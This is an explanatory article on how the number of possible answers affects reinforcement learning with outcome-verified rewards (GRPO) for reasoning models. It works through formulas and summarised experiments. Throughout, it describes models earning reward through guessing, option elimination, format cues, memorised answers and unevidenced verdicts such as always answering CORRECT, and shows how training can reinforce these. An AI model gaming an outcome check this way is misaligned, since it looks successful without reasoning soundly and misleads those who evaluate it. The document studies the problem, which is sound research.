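# Guessable Answers: How the Size of a Task's Answer Space Affects Training Rewards and Test Scores for Reasoning Models

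## What an outcome check sees, and when its target can be guessed

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers train and test many of them by outcome verification, in which a program called the verifier accepts or rejects a whole response based on its end result, such as a final number, a chosen option, or a passed software test. This check is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to read the steps. But it doesn't show whether the steps contributed to the answer, which matters most when a model could have reached the answer without them.

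A multiple-choice question might ask for the chance of getting exactly two heads in three tosses of a fair coin, with the options 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2. A model could list the eight equally likely sequences, count three with exactly two heads, and answer 3/8. It could also pick 3/8 because the question mentions three tosses and 3/8 is the only option containing a 3. The second method is worthless, since the chance of exactly two heads in four tosses is also 3/8, which contains no 4. But the verifier only compares the final answer with the answer key, so both responses earn the same reward.

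*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses separate indicators for correct reasoning and correct answers. The first equals 1 when the written reasoning is logically accurate and complete, and the second equals 1 when the final answer is correct. The reward is defined as the second indicator and does not include the first.

Whether the second reward is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that the verifier worked correctly if the goal is a correct final answer, but if the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. By that second standard, only the response that counted the sequences is process-correct.

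### From a verdict to a training signal

The term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training a family of open language models. The model attempts a question, a verifier checks the attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the verifier extracted the final number from each response and compared it with the answer key. A match earned 10 points and anything else zero. The training set had just under 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check.

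Outcome checks are appealing because, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, for many tasks it is hard to demonstrate good reasoning but easy to check the final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded their DeepSeek-R1-Zero model only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing explains practically none of that rise.

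That model learned through GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of complete responses, or rollouts; DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 16. The algorithm then scores each rollout against its own group:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

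Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the group for the coin question holds the two responses above and two that answer 1/4. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the response that counts the sequences and the one that looks for a 3 equally. Under outcome supervision, *DeepSeekMath* also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, so the faulty reasoning about the 3 is reinforced as much as the answer that follows it.

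When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, so the model learns nothing from the question. The formula also gives a success a larger advantage when successes are rarer in its group. One accepted rollout among 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, whereas each of eight accepted rollouts among 16 has an advantage of 1. A lucky answer to a question that the model otherwise fails is therefore reinforced unusually strongly. As Gupta and Joshi write, GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". The effect on a model over a whole training run depends on the guess rate, β, which is the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the correct answer.

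### The answers a format allows and the answers a model considers

The answer space of a question is the set of answers that its format allows. The bit is a natural unit for its size. If all n answers are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ n bits, roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to identify one of them.

| Format | Possible answers | Entropy in bits | Success of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
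| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Four options | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Ten options | 10 | 3.32 | 10% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.1% |

These figures depend only on the format, not on the model. If the coin question is asked without options, the format allows any fraction. But a model that has worked out only that there are eight equally likely sequences has just nine candidates left, from 0/8 to 8/8, and little reason to treat the two extremes as plausible. A model's effective answer space is the set of answers that remain plausible to it after it sees the question and its format, weighted by how plausible it finds each one. Two models can have very different effective answer spaces for the same question, and a model's space can shrink as it learns.

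A task can also have many possible answers and still include one that is easy to guess. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a task in which a model judges whether a program is faulty. To answer BUGGY, the model must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm that input. There may be an enormous number of possible inputs. But the model can also answer CORRECT without evidence, and no test can confirm that verdict, because tests can only expose faults. A model that answers CORRECT is therefore rewarded on every faulty program whose fault the tests miss. The number of possible inputs is a very misleading guide to how hard this reward is to earn.

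*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a model settles on an answer by cutting off its written reasoning at successive points and measuring how probable its eventual answer already was. The study ran RLVR on 40 tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and on 18 of them the trained model's answer barely depended on the reasoning. The model had in effect chosen its answer before writing. A yes/no format does not explain this, because the study chose tasks with several possible answers over binary ones. The result also does not show that the model was guessing. A network can compute the right answer internally and write the explanation afterwards, in which case the effective answer space is tiny because the model is competent. A narrow effective answer space makes an unearned success possible, but other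 evidence is needed to show that one has occurred.

### Why the likeliest answer matters more than average uncertainty

When answers differ in plausibility, the usual summary is Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, an average over all answers in which pᵢ is the probability of answer i. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), a paper on how much an attacker can infer about a secret, interprets this entropy as the average number of questions an optimal strategy needs to identify the secret. A model answering a test question, however, gets only one try.

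A guesser with one try does best by naming the most likely answer, and the chance of success is that answer's probability. *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy* (2008) calls this a trivial fact when the guesser has no further information, but it means that the quantity to measure is min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest probability, rather than Shannon entropy. The two are equal when all answers are equally likely. Otherwise min-entropy is smaller, sometimes by a lot.

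If one of ten options holds half the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, at about 5.6% each, the Shannon entropy is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 18, or about 2.6 bits. Six equally likely options have the same entropy, but a guess among them succeeds only one time in six, while guessing the favourite here succeeds half the time. The min-entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin flip, so for a guesser who picks the favourite, this question is no harder than a yes/no question. Allowing more possible answers does not necessarily make guessing harder. If the second half of the probability were spread evenly over 999 integers instead of nine options, the Shannon entropy would rise to about 6 bits, but the best guess would still succeed half the time.

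Training rollouts are random samples, so a language model won't always choose the favourite. If it draws its answer in proportion to these probabilities, it would be right about 28% of the time in the ten-option case. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are accurate, meaning that over many such questions the favourite is correct half the time. A model can be equally sure of a wrong option, in which case its min-entropy is just as low but its guesses nearly always fail. A concentrated distribution shows only how confident the model is, so we have to compare its answers with the answer key to learn whether that confidence makes them more likely to be correct.

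### The classical correction for guessing

Examiners of human students met the same problem when multiple-choice tests became common, and their remedy is still the standard one. Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses uniformly among n options on the rest. The expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives

k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 40% on four-option questions therefore implies that the test-taker knows the answers to 20% of them. Guessing on the remaining 80% gets a quarter of those right, which adds the other 20 points. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988), a teaching module for educational measurement, gives an equivalent formula for raw counts, in which the examiner divides the number of wrong answers by n − 1 and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. With four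 options, 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, the corrected score is 40 − 60/3 = 20.

The formula is accurate only if people or models who don't know an answer guess uniformly among all the options. Frary gives the example of a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option each time and guesses among the other three. On average, the student gets five right and ten wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of the zero expected under uniform guessing. Misinformation can make the corrected score negative, because a student who mistakes the right answer for a wrong one avoids it and scores below chance.

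When a model strongly favours one option, the error can be much bigger than in Frary's example. In the earlier case of ten options with half the probability on one of them, a model that always picks that option scores 50% without working anything out, yet the correction credits it with knowing 44% of the answers. The correction removes only what uniform guessing would explain, so it leaves nearly all of the score that comes from a good hunch.

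Frary considers "correction for guessing" a serious misnomer for this reason, and warns against reading a corrected score as an estimate of what the same person would get on a fill-in-the-blank test. People recognise answers that they could not produce, and since no theory predicts how often, only an experiment can show it. If no model leaves a question blank and every question has the same number of options, the correction only rescales the scores and does not change how the models rank. Its main use is to keep readers from thinking that a score of 40% on a four-option test means knowing 40% of the material.

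### Chance, elimination and recall

Chance is one possible explanation for an unearned correct answer, and the only one that depends directly on the number of possible answers. A random guess is right one time in four with four options and one time in a thousand with AIME's integer answers.

Elimination and format cues work differently. The coin response that looked for a 3 used a cue, and it would have been helpless had 3/4 been among the options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, treat random guessing and the elimination of weak distractors as separate sources of what they call spurious rewards, and model the guess rate as a mixture:

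β = (1 − λ) × q + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and q is the model's systematic preference for the correct option even when its reasoning is flawed. (q replaces the paper's symbol, which would clash with the score above.) With four options, λ = 0.5 and q = 0.6, flawed reasoning leads to the correct option 42.5% of the time. Raising the number of options to ten lowers this to 35%, because only the chance term shrinks. Reducing it much further would require the added distractors to be tempting enough to lower q too.

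A model can legitimately eliminate options, for example by substituting each one into an equation and finding that only one satisfies it. Examiners have also long been willing to credit partial knowledge, and the instructions that Frary recommends encourage students to guess once they can rule out an option. Elimination is a problem when a model discards options because of how they look, since that skill is useless on questions that don't list options.

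Recall of a memorised answer doesn't depend on the question's format. If a model met the coin question and its answer, 3/8, during earlier training, it can repeat 3/8 whether the question offers four options or none, and it can repeat a memorised AIME integer as easily as a memorised letter. The effective answer space has then shrunk to a single entry before any reasoning starts. Guo, Ge and colleagues ran their experiments on the older Qwen2 model because they were concerned that benchmark questions might have leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. Whether recall counts as unearned depends on the question. It is what a question about the capital of Australia is meant to measure, but on a competition problem it bypasses the test. No correction based on the number of possible answers will detect this.

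## How often flawed reasoning earns reward, and what theory predicts

How much unearned reward a model collects on a question depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of its responses whose reasoning is sound, and α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the correct answer. α can fall short of 1, because a model sometimes works a problem out properly and then writes down the wrong letter or breaks the required format. The third number is the guess rate, β. A response drawn at random is both sound and rewarded with probability pα, and both flawed and rewarded with probability (1 − p)β, so the flawed share of all rewarded responses is

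(1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Suppose a question is so hard that only one response in ten is sound. If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning guesses uniformly among n answers, so that β = 1/n, the formula gives:

| Possible answers | Chance that a response earns reward | Flawed share of rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 71% |
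| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 1% |

A blind guess among ten options succeeds one time in ten, yet flawed responses receive half the rewards because they outnumber sound ones nine to one. Their share falls quickly as the model improves. Once half the model's responses are sound, flawed ones receive only 22% of the rewards on a four-option question. Rewarding flawed reasoning is therefore mostly a problem on questions that a model can rarely solve.

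In practice β is rarely 1/n, because flawed reasoning can favour the correct option for reasons other than chance. Guo and colleagues' formula separates this preference from random guessing. They measured the combined effect of the two on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. A language model judged the answers and reasoning in sampled responses, and people checked its verdicts. Correct answers with flawed reasoning made up 24.1% of responses with two options and 9.5% with ten. Uniform guessing alone would have produced a fivefold drop, to 4.8%. If the two formats differed only in n, then by the formula about 6 of the 9.5 points come from preference and the rest from chance. That assumption is rough, since extra options can also make a model less likely to favour the correct one, but the estimate suggests that much of the unearned reward on ten-option questions is not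 due to luck.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) used the classical correction for guessing to estimate what share of a small model's correct answers uniform guessing would produce. Before any reinforcement learning, the estimate for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was 53% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options, and 30% and 23% on two sets of four-option mathematics questions.

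They also found guessable answers in MATH, a training set of about 7,500 competition problems without multiple-choice options. About 56% of its answers have a short, bounded form, such as a simple fraction or a whole number between −100 and 100. A model that always answers 2 scores 2.7%. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. The paper reports 20.6% as the score from picking among those ten at random, but each pick names only one answer, so the score would be about 2%. Blind guessing adds little at these rates, though a model's effective answer space may be much smaller.

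### Why sound reasoning still gains on average

Flawed reasoning can collect most of the rewards and still lose ground, because GRPO favours a response only if it beats its group's average. Wen, Liu and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that sound reasoning is likelier than flawed reasoning to end in the correct answer (α > β), that the group is large, and that it contains both successes and failures. The proof goes as follows:

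1. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so sound responses earn α on average and flawed responses earn β.
2. In a large group, the average reward is close to μ = pα + (1 − p)β.
3. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The average advantage is therefore (α − μ)/σ for sound responses and (β − μ)/σ for flawed ones.
4. Substituting the expression for μ turns these into (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and −p(α − β)/σ.

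Since σ is positive, the average advantage is positive for sound responses and negative for flawed ones whenever α > β. For the four-option question in the table, μ is 0.315 and σ is 0.46, so the average advantage is +1.26 for sound responses and −0.14 for flawed ones. Flawed responses receive 71% of the rewards in this example, but they make up 90% of all responses and receive 98.5% of the penalties.

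Gupta and Joshi describe the same cancellation for verifier errors in general. Sound and flawed responses both earn at least the false-positive rate, β, on average, so this shared reward cannot favour either. Subtracting the group average removes it and leaves a signal scaled by the gap between the rates at which the verifier accepts sound and flawed responses.

The signs of the average advantages don't depend on the group being large, though that assumption simplifies the algebra. For a given reward, a response's advantage depends only on the rest of the group's rewards, not on whether its reasoning was sound. Rewarded responses have positive advantages on average and unrewarded ones have negative advantages. Sound responses are rewarded more often, so their average advantage is higher than that of flawed ones. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, the average must be positive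 for sound responses and negative for flawed ones, even in a group of eight.

An individual response that reaches the right answer by luck still gets a positive advantage, and one with sound reasoning but a slip in its last line gets a negative one. The more serious limitation is that the proof relies only on sound reasoning producing correct answers more often, so training reinforces any other trait associated with more correct answers in the same way. Wen and colleagues use the argument to explain why responses grow longer during training, saying that long responses are correct more often than short ones. They also concede that a model may have picked up a bias that happens to produce correct answers, in which case training could strengthen it.

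### How much guessing slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned the gap between the two average advantages into a growth equation. They studied verifiers that sometimes accept wrong programs and reject right ones. The mathematics carries over if flawed reasoning takes the place of wrong programs and a correct final answer counts as acceptance. In its simplest form, with one kind of sound response and one kind of flawed response, the share of sound responses then changes at the rate

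dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and J = α − β is the verifier's Youden index, the rate at which it accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. The factor p(1 − p) enters twice because, when either kind of response is rare, an update only slightly changes the model's preference between the two, and a given change in preference only slightly moves the share p.

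Everything else in the equation is positive, so sound reasoning spreads if J is positive, dies out if J is negative, and doesn't change systematically if J is zero. With uniform guessing, J is α − 1/n, so training makes sound reasoning less common only if it does worse than a blind guess. On a yes/no question, it would have to be wrong more than half the time. A small answer space lowers J, but it cannot make J negative unless sound reasoning is that unreliable or flawed reasoning does better than chance.

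A small answer space slows learning, and the equation shows by how much. The table below keeps α at 0.9 and compares the initial learning speed at each answer-space size with the speed on a question with 1,000 possible answers.

| Possible answers | Relative speed when 10% of responses are sound | Relative speed when 1% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 9% |
| 4 | 45% | 16% |
| 10 | 67% | 29% |
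| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The slowdown is worst on the hardest questions. A correct answer earns a large advantage when sound responses are rare and guesses seldom succeed, but when a quarter of guesses succeed, the same sound response earns little more than any other correct answer. Rad and colleagues suggest that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but this rule of thumb leaves out σ, which can also rise when guesses succeed. With four options and 10% sound responses, J is 0.65, but the full equation puts the initial speed at only 42% of the speed under a perfect verifier.

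To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test verdicts. The training set had 10,239 problems, each group had eight responses, and each setting ran five times for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
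|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The effect of training clearly changed direction at J = 0. Accuracy collapsed when J was slightly negative, and it improved a little even when the verifier accepted 70% of wrong programs, as long as it accepted all the right ones. The two runs with J = 0.3 are the most informative about guessing, because a lucky guess is a false acceptance. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in the run with false acceptances and by 3.2 in the run with false rejections. The growth equation explains this difference better than the paper does. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 0.7 with the false acceptances and 1.6 with the false rejections, because accepting so many wrong programs makes the rewards much noisier. The paper connects the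 difference to how fast errors vanish late in training, but its own late-training rates favour the run with false acceptances.

The experiment gives less support to the claim in the paper's title, that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Training stopped with the curves at different heights, and the paper leaves open where they would have ended. The claim also fails in the theory once training includes the common penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward and the penalty then balance at a mixture of good and bad responses that depends on J, so a guessable format can leave a model with more flawed reasoning however long it trains.

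Random corruption is also less harmful than most real errors, because every wrong program has the same chance of acceptance and the model has nothing to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on software tests whose weaknesses occurred naturally. Training did not increase the share of accepted responses that were wrong in any of three model families, which agrees with the theory for a positive J. The theory also predicts that this share will shrink, but it shrank in only one family and stayed flat in the other two.

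### Lucky hits on questions the model cannot solve

The theorem is not useful for a question on which p is zero. Training then has no sound response to reinforce, so every reward goes to a flawed one, μ equals β, and the average advantage of flawed reasoning is zero. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier. Training can make an existing way of reasoning more common, but in their theoretical model it cannot create one that the language model never samples.

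Training on such a question still changes the model if some guesses are correct. A group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer 90% of the time with four options, but only 0.8% of the time with 1,000 possible answers. The model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers, but when a guess is correct, training reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it. If the question comes up again, the model can gradually learn which letter is correct while p stays at zero. β then rises towards 1 on that question, although both the theorem and the growth equation treat it as fixed.

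β can evidently become very high. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on logic puzzles, with a reward for the correct answer and a small one for the right format. Its accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but its reasoning often contained invalid steps. If, for example, a fifth of its responses were sound, the flawed ones must have been correct at least 89% of the time. J could then be no more than 0.11, which leaves hardly any pressure to reason better. Wen and colleagues expect the opposite course, in which training raises α, lowers β and widens the gap.

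GRPO gives rare correct responses extra weight, whether they come from insight or luck. In a group with n⁺ correct and n⁻ wrong responses, the advantage of a correct one simplifies to √(n⁻/n⁺). A single correct response among 32 therefore gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group.

In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) sampled 32 responses per question on AQuA and had a language model judge the reasoning. A correct answer was most likely to rest on flawed reasoning when it was the only correct one in its group, which is also when it received the largest possible advantage. In a separate experiment, they sorted questions by how many of the 32 answers were correct and fine-tuned a model on one correct response per question. On three multiple-choice datasets,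 the improvement was largest for questions with an intermediate number of correct answers and dropped steeply for questions with very few. The responses that GRPO would weight most heavily were thus poor training data, which led Schumann and Riezler to propose a correction for questions that look unsolvable.

However, the figure of 5.6 overstates the advantage a lucky guess usually gets on a multiple-choice question. If a model guesses uniformly among four options, about eight of 32 answers will be right, and each gets an advantage of only 1.7. Only about one in 900 such groups would have a single right answer. When a group does have just one, the more likely explanation is that the model nearly always picks the same wrong option and happened to pick the right one once. With 1,000 possible answers, a lucky guess usually gets the full 5.6, but only about 3% of groups of 32 contain one.

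A large advantage in one group doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct responses before and after GRPO training, and found that training mostly raised the probability of correct responses that were already likely, and rarely raised it for the least likely ones. This limits the harm from rare lucky guesses, but it also means that rare sound reasoning may not become more common.

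Wang and colleagues tried to remove the extra weight for rare successes altogether. In their variant, every correct response gets the same advantage, however rare it is, and the wrong responses share an equal and opposite total. A model with half a billion parameters trained this way scored 35.4% on AQuA, compared with 29.5% under GRPO, and 71.9% on a set of SAT mathematics questions, compared with 65.6%. On MATH-500, which has open answers, it scored 53.6%, compared with 56.6% under GRPO. Wang and colleagues credit the gains to weaker reinforcement of guesses, but the evidence for that is weak. The reported SAT scores are all consistent with a test of 64 questions, on which the gain would be four questions. Both models trained on MATH, which has no options to guess among. DAPO, a version of GRPO that keeps that extra weight, also did about as well on both multiple-choice tests.

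Ordinary outcome rewards can improve reasoning despite lucky guesses. When Schumann and Riezler trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AQuA, the share of its correct answers with valid reasoning rose from 47% to 64%. On a multiple-choice version of MATH that the model had not trained on, that share hardly moved, from 45.7% to 46.3%, while accuracy rose from 45% to 62.5%. Schumann and Riezler used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by σ, so the only correct answer in a group carried at most about twice the weight of a correct answer in an evenly split group.

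### When a shortcut competes with an honest attempt

The theorem assigns the same guess rate to all flawed responses. A response that eliminates implausible options and one that starts the right calculation but drops a minus sign both count as flawed, though their chances of success may differ a great deal. A model also has to choose its approach before it is clear whether the attempt will work.

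The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. On a four-option question, a model uses elimination half the time and tries to solve the problem directly the other half. Elimination finds the correct option 60% of the time. One in five direct attempts is sound from start to finish and always correct. The rest contain an error and end in a guess that is right a quarter of the time, so direct attempts succeed 40% of the time overall. The model's average accuracy is 50%, and the standard deviation, σ, is 0.5.

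| Kind of response | Share of all responses | Hit rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 50% | 60% | +0.2 |
| Honest attempt, sound throughout | 10% | 100% | +1.0 |
| Honest attempt with a slip | 40% | 25% | −0.5 |
| All honest attempts | 50% | 40% | −0.2 |

The theorem holds here. Sound responses have an average advantage of +1, and flawed responses have an average of −0.11 because their combined hit rate is 44%. But elimination has a positive advantage and honest attempts have a negative one, so training makes the model use elimination more often. Only honest attempts can produce sound reasoning, so it may become rarer even though every sound response earns a positive advantage.

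Training also favours sound attempts over those with slips, so honest attempts can overtake elimination if the model learns to avoid slips. In this example, about 47% of honest attempts would have to be sound, up from 20%. But if the model abandons honest attempts before reaching that point, it gets little further practice at them.

Removing the answer options makes elimination impossible, so honest attempts do better, with a hit rate of 20% or slightly more. Adding options can have the opposite effect. If the examiner adds six implausible ones, elimination still works 60% of the time, but a guess after a slip succeeds only 10% of the time. The hit rate of honest attempts therefore drops from 40% to 28%, which widens elimination's lead.

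Rad and colleagues' fuller model has room for several kinds of flawed response, but it gives all of them the same chance of acceptance, so no shortcut can pull ahead of the others. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the chances to differ. In their theory a model first picks a reasoning pattern and then produces an answer, and each pattern has a fixed success rate. The best policy under the training objective chooses a pattern with probability proportional to

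(its original probability) × exp(success rate / c)

where c is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. They give 0.001 as a typical value. A pattern that succeeds 60% of the time then gains a factor of e²⁰⁰ over one that succeeds 40% of the time, so the original preference hardly matters. The formula contains success rates and nothing about validity, so it selects elimination in the example above.

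If the honest method does have the highest success rate, theory predicts that it will eventually dominate, but a good shortcut can delay this for a long time. Chen and colleagues show that the delay arises when the shortcut's success rate is above the model's current average. The model then uses both methods more and worse ones less, and the shortcut can account for most of the increase if the model used it more often at the start. The time the honest method takes to dominate can grow faster than exponentially as its initial share shrinks.

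Their experiments on arithmetic puzzles and difficult MATH problems fit the first part of this account. After training, models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes barely changed. Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that these success rates stay fixed. This assumption is pessimistic when a shortcut competes with an honest attempt, because the honest attempt's success rate cannot catch up if practice never reduces its errors.

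## Training experiments that change the options or the form of the answer

If easily guessed rewards hold a model back, it should learn more from the same questions when they have more options. Guo and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro. They took 9,417 questions with ten options each, set 1,413 aside for testing, and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by keeping the correct one and drawing distractors at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B with GRPO separately on each version, including the ten-option original, and tested every trained model on all five. The table gives accuracy on the two-option and ten-option versions.

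| Options in training | Llama, two-option test | Llama, ten-option test | Qwen, two-option test | Qwen, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

On the ten-option test, training with ten options beat training with two by 6.2 points for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. More than half of that gain came from increasing the options from two to four, which also cuts the chance of a lucky guess the most. On the two-option test, however, training with two options beat training with ten by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen. Averaged over all five tests, Llama did best after training with six options and Qwen after training with four, and for Qwen ten options were no better than two. Guo and colleagues conclude that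 the impact of option count "is overestimated", and that it matters more whether training and test questions have the same number of options.

### Guessing or an unfamiliar format

Good evidence supports the format explanation. Guo and colleagues rearranged the ten-option test so that each letter from A to J was correct equally often, then counted how often the models chose each letter. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often, while after ten-option training their choices were nearly even. Two-option training only rewards A or B, so part of the poor score on ten options comes from a habit of choosing those letters, not from poor reasoning.

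Mixed training supports the same conclusion. On an equal mix of all five versions, a blind guess is right 23% of the time, more than twice as often as with ten options. Yet models trained on the mix did as well on average across the five tests as models trained on ten options, and scored only about a point lower on the ten-option test.

Results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, are harder to explain by format alone. Two-option training raised its two-option score from 81.9% to 86.1%, but its ten-option score only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Ten-option training raised the ten-option score to 67.9% and the two-option score to 83.8%. The format mismatch is equally large in both directions, but ten-option training improved the score on the other format by 1.9 points, while two-option training improved it by only 0.3.

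In another experiment, Guo and colleagues had language models add eight distractors to each of the two-option questions. Accuracy on the ten-option test rose to about 56% for Llama and 51% for Qwen, whether the model wrote its own distractors or a much larger model did. Guo and colleagues count this in favour of matching formats. But the extra options also cut the success rate of a blind guess from 50% to 10%, so the experiment doesn't distinguish that explanation from one based on guessing, which also predicts an improvement.

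With the classical correction for guessing applied to the table, Llama's score after two-option training is 61% on the two-option test and 47% on the ten-option test, and Qwen's scores are 55% and 41%. After ten-option training, Llama's corrected score is 54% on both tests, and Qwen's is higher on the ten-option test (45%) than on the two-option test (37%). Two-option training evidently teaches the models something that helps mainly when there are two options. This could be harmless familiarity with the layout or a way of comparing two candidates without solving the problem. The second would be both an adaptation to the format and a shortcut, so those two explanations are not mutually exclusive.

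Questions without options would help to separate reasoning ability from skill at comparing options, because the latter is useless there. All five tests in this experiment were multiple-choice and measured whether the answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was valid. The results therefore support only the conclusion that option count has a modest effect on multiple-choice accuracy, which is narrower than the one Guo and colleagues draw. The effect of option count on reasoning remains unknown.

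### Tempting and feeble distractors

Reducing the number of options by random draw also changes their quality, because a two-option question keeps the most tempting of the original nine distractors only one time in nine. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every training question had two options and they chose the distractor deliberately. They sampled eight answers to each question and defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. Accuracy on the ten-option test was as follows, with ordinary ten-option training for comparison.

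| Distractors in training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| One at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

A blind guess is right half the time in each of the first three rows, so option count can't explain the differences between them. A weak distractor lowered scores by 3.1 and 6.8 points compared with a random one, while the strongest distractor raised them by less than a point. Even with the strongest distractor, two-option training scored 5.4 and 3.1 points lower than ten-option training, though the mismatch in format may account for some of that gap.

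The effective answer space helps explain these results. A distractor enlarges that space only if the model in training finds it plausible, so a two-option question with an absurd distractor effectively has one answer. When Guo and colleagues used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 to identify the strongest distractors, training results were slightly worse than with random distractors, at 51.1% for Llama and 46.4% for Qwen.

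Models trained with weak distractors may have fallen behind because they had too few informative questions, and not only because lucky guesses reinforced bad reasoning. With the weakest distractors, the share of questions on which every sampled answer was correct rose quickly during training, and responses became shorter. Under GRPO, models learn nothing from questions on which every sampled answer is correct.

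The proposed method, iterative distractor curation, rewrites a question's wrong options (distractors) but keeps the question and correct answer. A language model generates new distractors, and the model to be trained answers the question to show which ones it picks. The method first replaces distractors that the model never picks. After that, each round replaces the weakest remaining distractor if a stronger one is found. Guo and colleagues ran seven rounds on about 10,000 four-option questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and averaged the training results over five medical tests.

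| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original four options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten as short-answer questions | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Curated distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are over the untrained models. Compared with training on the original questions, curation added 1.7 and 2.5 points. Removing the options, which some laboratories do to prevent guessing, raised Llama's score by about a point but did not help Qwen. However, four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which puts models trained without options at a disadvantage. The fifth, PubMedQA, lists no options, though its only possible answers are yes, no and maybe. On that test, all three option-free versions scored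 higher than curation for Llama but lower for Qwen.

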